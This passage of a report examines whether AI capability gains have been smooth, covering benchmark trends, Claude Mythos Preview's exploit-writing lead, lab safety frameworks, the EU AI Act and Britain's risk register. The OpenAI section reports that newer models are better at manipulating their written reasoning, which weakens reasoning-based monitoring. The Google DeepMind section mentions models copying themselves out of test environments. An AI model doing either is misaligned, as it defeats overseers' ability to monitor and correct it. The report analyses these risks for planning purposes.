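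Institutional lessons should last longer than technical ones. A filter built around one model's faults may be useless against the next model, but an office that can demand records and has staff able to read them would still help. The best check on technical defences would be to test them repeatedly against stronger attackers. Narayanan's template for this is the Cyber Grand Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which automated systems attacked and defended software against one another in seconds. It ended in 2016, and as far as he knew in 2025, nobody had repeated it.

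## Has AI progress been smooth so far?

Gradual progress might let governments learn, or it might make them complacent. Both arguments assume that AI has been improving gradually, which researchers can now check. On most measures, general ability rose fairly steadily until 2024 and has risen faster since. In hacking, one model released to a few companies in April 2026 was several months ahead of the trend.

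### Predicting scores from computing power

Shah and colleagues supported Google DeepMind's assumption of continuity with studies of models built up to 2024. Owen (2024) used smaller models to predict how models trained with ten times as much computing power would score on BIG-Bench and MMLU, two large collections of questions on many subjects. The predictions were off by up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted a model's average error rate across 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of that model's computing power. Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that three underlying factors explained most of the differences between models on eight benchmarks. The main factor, something like general competence, rose smoothly as computing power grew 100,000-fold.

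An error of 20 points can still cause unpleasant surprises. If the forecast is 50%, the new model might answer as few as 30% of the questions correctly or as many as 70%.

Performance on single tasks was harder to predict. On some tasks, larger models did no better than small ones up to a certain size and then improved abruptly, a pattern that researchers call emergence. Most of these gains were below 50 points. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90%. These included GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, a task that asks whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Researchers had chosen that task because it misled language models. Each leap came with roughly a tenfold increase in training computing power or more, so there were no models in between that could have shown a gradual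 rise.

All-or-nothing scoring can create a leap too, by the same arithmetic as in the fifty-step tasks. Suppose that a test asks for ten-digit answers and gives credit only if every digit is right. Five successive models might do as follows:

| Model | Single digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 80% | 11% |
| 4 | 90% | 35% |
| 5 | 99% | 90% |

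A short test makes the leap look even more sudden. With 100 questions, model 1 has a 55% chance of getting every answer wrong, and its developers might record that it can't do the task. With 10,000 questions, it would get about 60 right and model 2 about 280, so the improvement would be obvious while both models were still far from useful. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) found that most of the apparent leaps in BIG-Bench involved exact-match or multiple-choice scoring.

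Most of these studies also changed only a model's size, not how people used it. Shah and colleagues warn that someone outside a company might discover a much better way to use a model it already sells. The model's users would then gain new abilities at once, with no new release to test first.

### The bend of 2024

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 128 on the research group Epoch AI's capability index in May 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. The best score has risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before.

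METR measures something different, the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming, and works out the length at which a given model succeeds half the time. Epoch AI finds that this measure has grown about 40% faster since October 2024. Because task length grows by doubling, that is like a doubling time falling from seven months to five. The newsletter Understanding AI lists some of METR's estimates:

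| Model | Release | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Between GPT-4 and o1, the length doubled about every six months, and between o1 and Opus 4.6, about every three and a half months. Those rates depend on the choice of models, and the last estimate is very uncertain, so Epoch AI's 40% figure is a better guide to the size of the change.

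The bend roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's o1 was among the first. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the bend more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each of four records and checking which best predicted the following six months. The records were the capability index, METR's task lengths, a mathematics index and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, the most accurate forecast came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast, so the change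 of 2024 probably included a jump as well as an acceleration.

Several other curves predicted nearly as well as the two straight lines, including some that keep getting steeper. Two straight lines imply that the pace rose once and then stayed constant, whereas a steepening curve implies that it is still rising. The difference matters for planning, but these data aren't enough to show which is right.

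WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies had not focused their training on tasks of that kind. The three measures that did show acceleration consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. The acceleration may therefore be narrower than the phrase "general ability" suggests.

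### Claude Mythos Preview and hacking

The best candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and made available only to selected partners. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a separate index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Both models were very probably ahead of the trend, but the intervals overlap, so the gap between them is uncertain.

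People disagreed at first about whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI found two reasons. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Many of the first comparisons also relied on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum, which can hide a large gap in ability. Newer benchmarks did show a large gap, including ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser.

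The jump was clearest in writing exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw in a program. An attacker must first find a flaw and then write an exploit for it, and the benchmarks mostly measure the second step. Mythos Preview could often write an exploit that let an attacker run any code they liked on the target machine, which earlier models could rarely do.

Evidence about finding flaws is harder to interpret. Among 21 large organisations, publicly recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so they were also searching much harder. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools to look for flaws. When they tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.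 Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that the main gains were in sorting real and serious flaws from the rest.

The seven-month lead is an average, and an average can hide a threshold effect. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a simulated computer network called Cooling Tower, in which an AI agent has to carry out a long attack from start to finish. Mythos Preview succeeded in three attempts out of ten, while every other model failed all ten. Epoch AI couldn't include this result in its index because the institute had not published the model's average progress through the attack. For someone who defends such a network, the change from no successful attacks to some matters more than the index score.

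### Was it a general jump?

Mythos Preview also stood out in general ability, at least by Anthropic's own measure. The company calculates its own version of Epoch AI's index from internal and public benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. In the technical report on its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line through the scores of its best models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the line, within the margin of error.

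Mythos Preview still scored higher than Opus 4.7, so Opus 4.7 doesn't rule out a real jump, but it suggests that the jump came from model size. The Mythos models belong to a larger class than the Opus models, and the Opus line was still following its earlier trend. If size explains most of the gain, progress may have been fairly smooth relative to computing power, even though it looked sudden over time.

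Anthropic's estimates of how much its progress had sped up depended heavily on when it assumed the faster period began. Progress was 1.9 times as fast as before if that period began with Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6. The higher figure covers only two months and depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview. Outside checks were limited. The technology writer Ramez Naam used an AI system to help convert Mythos Preview's score to the public scale and got a less impressive result, though at least one older score in his conversion doesn't match the public figure.

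METR estimated that Mythos Preview could complete tasks that would take a person at least 16 hours. It could give only a lower limit because its test had too few long tasks. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that would take a person eight hours or longer, to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

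Even so, models were improving faster than some specialists expected. In January 2026, the longest tasks that AI models had been measured completing took about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra guessed 24, and thought there was only a 20% chance of less than about 15. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by early March she considered her forecast much too low (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She had allowed for some acceleration, so an official who extended the old trend would have been further off.

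### The pace at Anthropic

METR's autumn investigation at Anthropic found that the company's models after Mythos Preview had probably not returned to the old rate of improvement, as they should have if Mythos Preview had been a single jump. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure for well-defined tasks were about 1.3 or 3.

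The interval covers only the noise in the scores. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to public benchmarks than its rivals' models, in which case the 1.4 understates their progress.

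Outsiders can't easily choose between these explanations because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain even after seeing it. Lorica reports that METR was confident, however, that faster growth in training computing power did not explain the acceleration.

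In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph using only the largest class of model that Anthropic had at each date. The points fitted a jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had ruled out a jump with no change of pace, but not a jump followed by faster progress.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised a more basic doubt about whether the 2024 bend in the trend was industry-wide. The industry's trend bent because OpenAI's did, and OpenAI had the best models at the time. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Perhaps each company speeds up once, when it starts to use reinforcement learning on a large scale, and Anthropic started later.

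If Anthropic has had a single speed-up, its index should keep rising at about the current rate of 29 points a year. If AI assistance is the main cause of the speed-up, as METR tentatively believes it now is, the research feedback loop should raise the index by more than that in the coming year. METR accepts that other factors mattered more in late 2025, which leaves some room for nostalgebraist's explanation. But METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration within the next year.

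In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR's tests of public models produced more mixed results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker at work that required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. If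 choosing the right question matters as much to research as running experiments, these weaknesses could slow the feedback loop even while programming scores rise rapidly.

### A sharper break at OpenAI

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of a different measure, pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage when a language model learns to predict text, before developers train it to solve problems or hold conversations, and the loss measures its prediction errors. Researchers often express this loss as perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as unsure about the next piece of text as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better for both.

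*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, measured on the same sample of the company's own computer code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it.

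That change is much larger than any in the capability indexes, but it may partly reflect catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI was widely reported to have had trouble scaling up its pretraining for two years. In about March 2026, close to the break, it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied the improvements its researchers had accumulated, and used computing power that had been growing in the meantime.

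This closely resembles the plateau that Leicht warned about, on the scale of a single company. It also makes the size of the break hard to judge, because a stall lowers the earlier rate of progress and makes a return to normal look like an enormous acceleration. By AI Impacts' convention, a company that only caught up with its trend from before the stall would not have made a jump. OpenAI's record begins with GPT-3.5 in 2022, so there are few models for estimating that earlier trend.

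A break in loss need not mean an equal break in ability, either. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Anyone who tracked only the loss would have missed most of the change in 2024. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) also stresses that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's.

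In 2026 the two kinds of measure diverged in the other direction. The loss broke sharply from its trend, while Epoch AI's index and a similar one from METR did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that a METR research note of 5 December suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output. Benchmarks often let a model write at length before it answers, so a model that predicts text better may not score higher if it uses that space less well. This is only a hypothesis, but if it is right, part of the gain in pretraining could show up later, once developers learn to exploit it.

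Outsiders have this evidence only because OpenAI chose to publish it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that the figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. If OpenAI had withheld the figures for that reason, regulators who relied on public data would not have seen the sharpest break in the 2026 record.

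### Google DeepMind's steadier record

Progress at Google DeepMind looked smoother. In October 2026 the company reported that AI had not significantly accelerated its progress and that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

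The News International reported that by late November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in its recent gains. This is hard to reconcile fully with the October report. AI might have become much more useful within a few weeks, or Kavukcuoglu might have used a looser standard than the report's. A chief executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than an index, but it is a reason not to treat the October report as conclusive.

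Internal data from OpenAI and Google also suggest that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of how long a task AI can complete with figures for real tasks at the two companies. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Between June and October, the length of real tasks AI could complete at OpenAI also grew much more slowly than the estimates implied.

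Naam argues convincingly against taking task lengths literally. If a benchmark suggests that AI can do a month's work alone, it may manage closer to a day's work in an office. But a constant exaggeration wouldn't change the trend, so the evidence on growth matters more here, and four months is a short time over which to judge growth.

Forecasters have nevertheless moved sharply towards earlier dates. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author with the earliest forecast put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at 50%. They now see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

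These forecasts shouldn't count as separate evidence that progress has accelerated. They rest mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company, and if that estimate is too high, the forecasts are probably too early. They do show how much such forecasts depend on a few uncertain measurements. In a single update, the group moved its most likely date earlier by more than a year, which is longer than many governments take to consult on a law.

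### What the scales can detect

Whether progress looks smooth depends partly on how researchers build the scale. Epoch AI's index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If a is 1, a model that improves from 27% to 50% gains one unit of capability, as does one that improves from 95% to 98%. Those gains are equal because of the formula rather than the data, and a different curve could make the same history look a little steeper or flatter.

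The choice of benchmarks matters more. From 2024 onwards, researchers produced many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning models had learned. These tests separate models about one and a half times as sharply as older tests do. Part of the bend in the index could therefore come from the new tests rather than the models. METR's original measure has a similar weakness. Its shortest tasks came from one collection and most of the longer ones from another, and the trend steepens at about the point where models had mastered the short tasks. The two bends of 2024 may share a cause, so they support each other less than they seem to.

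When progress is measured by the length of tasks AI can complete, the size of a jump also depends on whether it is counted in hours or doublings, and on how long a doubling usually takes. In the two and a half months up to Opus 4.6, the best result rose from about 5 hours to about 12. That gain of 7 hours was larger than all earlier progress combined, but it was only a little over one doubling. If a doubling normally takes seven months, the gain put progress about six months ahead of the trend. If it normally takes four, the gain put progress only about two and a half months ahead. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At four months per doubling, that range covers more than a year of progress.

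The available measures are coarse, but they support acceleration better than a general jump. Several measures of programming and mathematics have risen faster since 2024, and Anthropic's progress has probably sped up since late 2025, although the cause and size of both changes remain in dispute. There is fairly clear evidence of a narrow jump in exploit writing, equal to some months of progress. The best evidence for a general jump is the step to reasoning models in 2024 and Mythos Preview's lead of about five months on Anthropic's own index. Either would fall far short of AI Impacts' threshold of ten years of progress.

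But the scales are least reliable at the top, where the next jump would appear. When a model completes nearly every task in a test, its score can't show whether it is slightly or vastly better than its predecessor. METR could report only that Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, and it would have had to say much the same about a far more capable system.

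## Have AI labs and governments planned for continuity?

If smooth progress makes institutions complacent, signs of this should appear in their plans. AI companies have published safety plans, and governments have passed laws and compiled lists of national risks, without knowing how AI would develop. Some of these documents include an explicit forecast that progress will stay gradual. Others contain details that depend on gradual progress, such as how often a company tests its models. Neither proves that smooth progress shaped the plan. An official who already wants light rules may cite a reassuring forecast to justify them, so the timing of a decision and the other reasons for it also matter.

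### Google DeepMind's written assumption

The clearest example is Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, in which Shah and colleagues make "approximate continuity" one of five core assumptions. They expect no large jumps in AI capabilities relative to inputs, so they conclude that their approach "does not need to be robust to arbitrarily capable AI systems".

The reasoning is that a company that can predict an ability can build the defences first. For example, it can improve its detection of misuse before its models become good at hacking, and strengthen its test environments before a model could copy itself out of them. Shah and colleagues think they would very probably have missed some major problem if AI went in one step from chatbots to systems that made all human work obsolete.

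They can accept sudden gains within three limits:

- **Not too large.** No single step takes a model from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably. The harms that most concern them require complex plans, which an unreliable model would probably fail to complete.
- **Not too frequent.** Surprises are rare enough for the company to deal with each one at reasonable expense.
- **Not too general.** Each gain affects a narrow skill, so the model's weaker abilities still limit what it can do.

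Claude Mythos Preview roughly fits within these limits. Its lead was greatest in one field, and it completed the simulated Cooling Tower attack in three of ten attempts, which is far from reliable. But at that rate, an attacker who can easily try ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The first limit therefore offers less protection against attacks that people can easily repeat than against plans that get only one chance.

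Shah and colleagues also say that less predictable progress requires wider safety margins. Suppose a company needs safeguards in place before a model reaches 100 points on some index, and accepts a 1% chance of being late. If its forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the safeguards must be ready when the forecast reaches about 95. With a standard deviation of 6 points, they must be ready at about 86, which is about eleven months earlier if progress runs at 10 points a year. A company can handle a few surprises with emergency projects, but Shah and colleagues consider this too expensive as a general strategy. They say no company could afford adequate protection if progress were completely unpredictable.

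The assumption is narrower than those behind the Ten Year Rule or Britain's influenza plan, because it doesn't limit how much AI can improve in a given period. It allows for abrupt progress from one month to the next if AI takes over AI research.

Smooth progress appears to be one cause here. Shah and colleagues cite the rarity of jumps in other technologies and the fairly predictable benchmark scores of past models, and they explicitly use this evidence to justify leaving some dangers for later. Another cause was their view that powerful AI might plausibly arrive by 2030, which led them to favour methods that a company could apply quickly to existing systems over theoretical work that might take many years.

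### OpenAI's change of view

In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* said the company had once seen AGI's arrival as a single discontinuous moment, when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. The company now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

OpenAI said that expecting continuous progress changed what counted as careful behaviour. If a sudden break is coming, developers can only practise for it, by treating weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI did this in 2019, when it at first withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. If progress is continuous, developers learn from the current system how to make the next one safe, so releasing systems helps safety. OpenAI still said it might limit a dangerous model to trusted users or keep it in a controlled setting,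 and that lessons from earlier models were useful but not definitive.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction from AI, published a staff member's reply to OpenAI, *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*. The reply points out that continuous progress need not be slow or safe. On the page it responds to, OpenAI predicted that the world after AGI would probably differ from today's more than today's world differs from that of the 1500s, and that the transformation would start within a few years. Predicting such an upheaval doesn't make it manageable. The reply also objects that OpenAI was relying on the unproven assumption that more intelligent AI would help solve the problem of controlling AI.

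The criticism of the word "continuous" is correct. OpenAI also needed to claim that each system would resemble the next closely enough, and for long enough, for people to learn from it and act.

The reply also suggests that OpenAI had a motive to change its mind about something, because its earlier views would have condemned the decisions it was making. This is possible, but the public record can't settle it. OpenAI began selling access to its models in 2020, and its forecasts and business changed over the same years. Revenue gave it a reason to release systems whatever it believed about sudden jumps in AI progress.

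OpenAI's tone was very different by September 2026. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that internal results led him to strongly expect that progress could continue at its recent speed into recursive self-improvement, in which AI increasingly drives its own development. He expected further "capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" in the next few years. He worried that no one was prepared for the consequences, and thought no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

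Pachocki seems to use "jumps" to mean large changes over a few years, such as the one since 2023, and not single steps above the trend. His essay therefore doesn't reject the 2025 view that AGI would arrive through a series of systems. It is closer to MIRI's point that progress can follow a trend and still be too fast to handle.

He also describes a safeguard that is weakening. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning that its models write out before they answer, but this is becoming less dependable because newer models can do more without writing anything out and are better at manipulating their own reasoning. Lessons from one generation of systems may therefore stop applying to later ones, even when no generation is a surprise.

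Competition can evidently keep a company advancing its AI even after it has become more alarmed about the risks. If OpenAI's releases had depended only on its forecast, greater alarm should have slowed it down. Pachocki said that OpenAI would withhold further scaling as needed, and he called for mandatory safety standards and international coordination. But he also wrote that the company was directing its research towards self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier, and that a general acceleration might not be the right choice for researchers collectively.

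### Test intervals and safety buffers

Many AI companies have also published policies that link dangerous abilities to protective measures. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these policies. A company can't test a model continuously, so it has to guess how much ability might rise between tests.

In the first version of its framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Effective computing power also counts improvements in software, and fine-tuning is the further training that adapts a finished model. In the February 2025 version, the company defined an alert threshold, a score showing that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. It said it might test more often or move the threshold if faster progress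 made its safety buffer too small. Early-warning tests remained at the core of the framework when Google DeepMind (2025) revised it that September. In April 2026, the company added "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

A hypothetical company shows what such a buffer can handle. It tests its models every six months, and their scores have risen by 10 points a year. The alert threshold is 90 and the dangerous level is 100. Its latest model scored 89, so it did not set off the alert.

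| What happens next | Score at the next test | Time left before 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The trend holds | 94 | About seven months |
| The pace doubles | 99 | Under three weeks |
| One release adds 12 points | 101 | None |

The company can deal with a lasting acceleration by testing more often, if it notices in time. If the testing interval is based on effective computing power, tests automatically become more frequent as growth speeds up. A sixfold increase takes about nine months if effective computing power grows tenfold a year, and less than five if it grows a hundredfold. Neither testing more often nor basing the interval on computing power gives advance warning of a jump in capabilities that is large relative to the growth in computing power.

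Companies might still notice the jump, because they normally test a new model before releasing it, but they would lose the time to prepare. They would have a finished, valuable product without the safeguards it needed, and their policy would work only if they were willing to keep it off the market. Staff might also be using the model inside the company before the tests were complete.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, scheduled tests for every fourfold increase in effective computing power or every three months. The February 2026 version was looser in some respects. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. It also published a list of safety goals but said they were not hard commitments. If Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before, as METR estimates,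 they improve about as much in the six months between reports as they used to in a year.

The looser commitments don't show that Anthropic expected smooth progress, because a company may expect a dangerous acceleration and still refuse to stop alone. Mengesha and colleagues note that the February policy made any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by rivals, and the current policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

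OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 depends on trends in a different way. It gave a lagging and a leading indicator that AI had reached its "critical" level of self-improvement. The lagging indicator was that a generation of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, took a fifth of the time it had taken in 2024, or about four weeks, and that this pace lasted for several months. A single jump wouldn't meet this condition, and three months at that pace would produce about three new generations before anyone could confirm it. The leading indicator, a research agent of superhuman ability, could apply at once. Protection against a jump therefore depends on whether OpenAI can recognise such an agent when it first appears.

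The companies that wrote these trend-based policies had clearly considered faster progress. The policies are therefore better evidence that planning for a jump is hard than that the companies were complacent.

### The European Union's computing threshold

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the basic steps of computer arithmetic). Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will.

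The threshold works only while training computation remains a fair guide to ability. If a new training method were ten times as efficient as the old one, a developer could use 10²⁴ operations to build a model as capable as one that used to need 10²⁵, and the presumption would not apply. If efficiency instead improved threefold each year, the same tenfold gain would take about two years, which would give officials time to revise the threshold.

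If a model already above the threshold suddenly becomes much more capable, the full set of duties still applies, but the threshold doesn't help officials distinguish an exceptionally dangerous model from an ordinary leading one. Modifications that use little computation are an even harder problem. Under Commission guidelines of July 2025, a firm that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Reinforcement learning or a better way of using a finished model could bring a large gain with much less computation.

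The legislators anticipated some of this. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and can consider the model's benchmark results and number of users. It can also change the threshold, but the European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. Designating a single model would therefore probably be the quicker response to a sudden jump in capabilities.

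Complacency seems to explain little about the threshold. Officials can estimate computation before a developer finishes training a model but can test its abilities only later, so a computing threshold is useful even to someone who expects sudden jumps in ability. The Act's history is more revealing, because its drafters had planned for the AI they knew. The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, classified AI mainly by its use, such as screening job applicants, and had no special rules for general-purpose models. Member states began to add some in 2022, and the work became urgent when ChatGPT was released that November. The new rules applied from August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, almost four years after ChatGPT's release.

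### Britain's risk register

Britain's register of national risks has changed since it put influenza first. The current edition, published in July 2026, gives a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen a 5–25% chance over five years and the highest impact score. Its treatment of AI still depends on how far ahead officials look and whether they class AI as an emergency, and both choices could matter in a sudden change.

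According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials judge the likelihood of malicious acts over two years and of all other risks over five. Mengesha and colleagues write that the confidential assessment behind the register leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, which is too broad a description of the current method. In 2023, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, welcomed the increase from two years to five for non-malicious risks.

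A risk's rating can depend heavily on the time horizon. After eight smooth years, the analyst thinks a jump is unlikely in an ordinary year but has a 35% chance in the year when AI automates research. If she expects that automation in the fifth year from now, she would put the chance of a jump in the next two years at about 4%, which falls in the third of the register's five likelihood bands. Over five years, her estimate would be about 41%, well inside the top band.

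The same technical jump could also fall under both horizons. Officials would assess the risk over two years if criminals used a new model to attack the water supply, but over five years if the model did the damage without anyone intending it. The government uses the shorter horizon for malicious threats because they change quickly. Rapid change makes distant forecasts less reliable, but it also means preparations may need to begin sooner.

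The second choice was to class AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Chronic risks are continuous challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life, while acute risks are distinct events, such as a flood or a terrorist attack, that need an emergency response. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* assesses chronic risks separately. Those responsible for each acute risk must also show how chronic risks could make it worse, so AI does enter the emergency plans, for example as a way to speed up cyberattacks.

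This works well if AI mainly makes familiar emergencies somewhat worse. A jump could produce an emergency that has no entry of its own, and therefore no agreed worst case or department in charge. In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next edition would include scenarios where people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office that the 2025 register treated AI as a chronic risk and that the technology department's own AI risk register included such scenarios. None of the new risks described in the guide to the July edition concerns loss of control.

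Some British officials had considered faster AI progress. In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030, including "Take-off" and "Slow Burn". Mengesha and colleagues object that the scenarios describe possible futures but don't focus on what the government would need to be able to do in each. The government also reviewed 23 of its general emergency-response capabilities that year. Mengesha and colleagues considered this review the only active British route to preparing for an acute AI crisis.

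In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could unfold "quicker and wider" than the major incidents governments are designed to handle. Ministers would also look at ways to report near misses and at strengthening a cybersecurity bill then before Parliament. The announcement promised to develop new expertise and abilities, which implies that the existing ones were insufficient.

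There is little sign that smooth AI progress caused the original classification. In 2023, after an outside review of its methods, the Cabinet Office limited the register to distinct events for every kind of risk, to make it more useful to emergency planners. AI then went into the category for slow pressures. Officials can plan for continuity even if no one has forecast it, because a form designed for other risks has no place for a gradual trend that turns into an emergency.

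### The reaction to GPT-5

The best example of smooth progress directly changing people's minds is OpenAI's release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of speculation about a successor to GPT-4. OpenAI compared the model to having a team of experts with doctorates on call, but many users were disappointed. The launch presentation had badly drawn charts, and a fault in the system that chose between fast and slow versions of the model made it seem less capable on the first day. OpenAI had also removed older models that people liked, and brought one back for paying customers after complaints. Commentators began to ask whether AI had reached a plateau.

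METR's measurements put GPT-5 close to the long-run trend in AI progress. METR first estimated that GPT-5 could complete tasks that took a skilled person about 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for o3, released less than four months earlier. At that rate, task length doubles roughly every six and a half months, compared with about seven months over the long run. METR's later, expanded test put GPT-5 at about three hours.

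The disappointment with GPT-5 depended largely on which earlier model people compared it with. GPT-5 could handle tasks about 45 times as long as GPT-4 could in 2023, but regular users had already seen most of that improvement in the models released in between. OpenAI had wanted to avoid surprising people by releasing AI in steps, and this worked so well that some people thought progress had stalled when GPT-5 came out.

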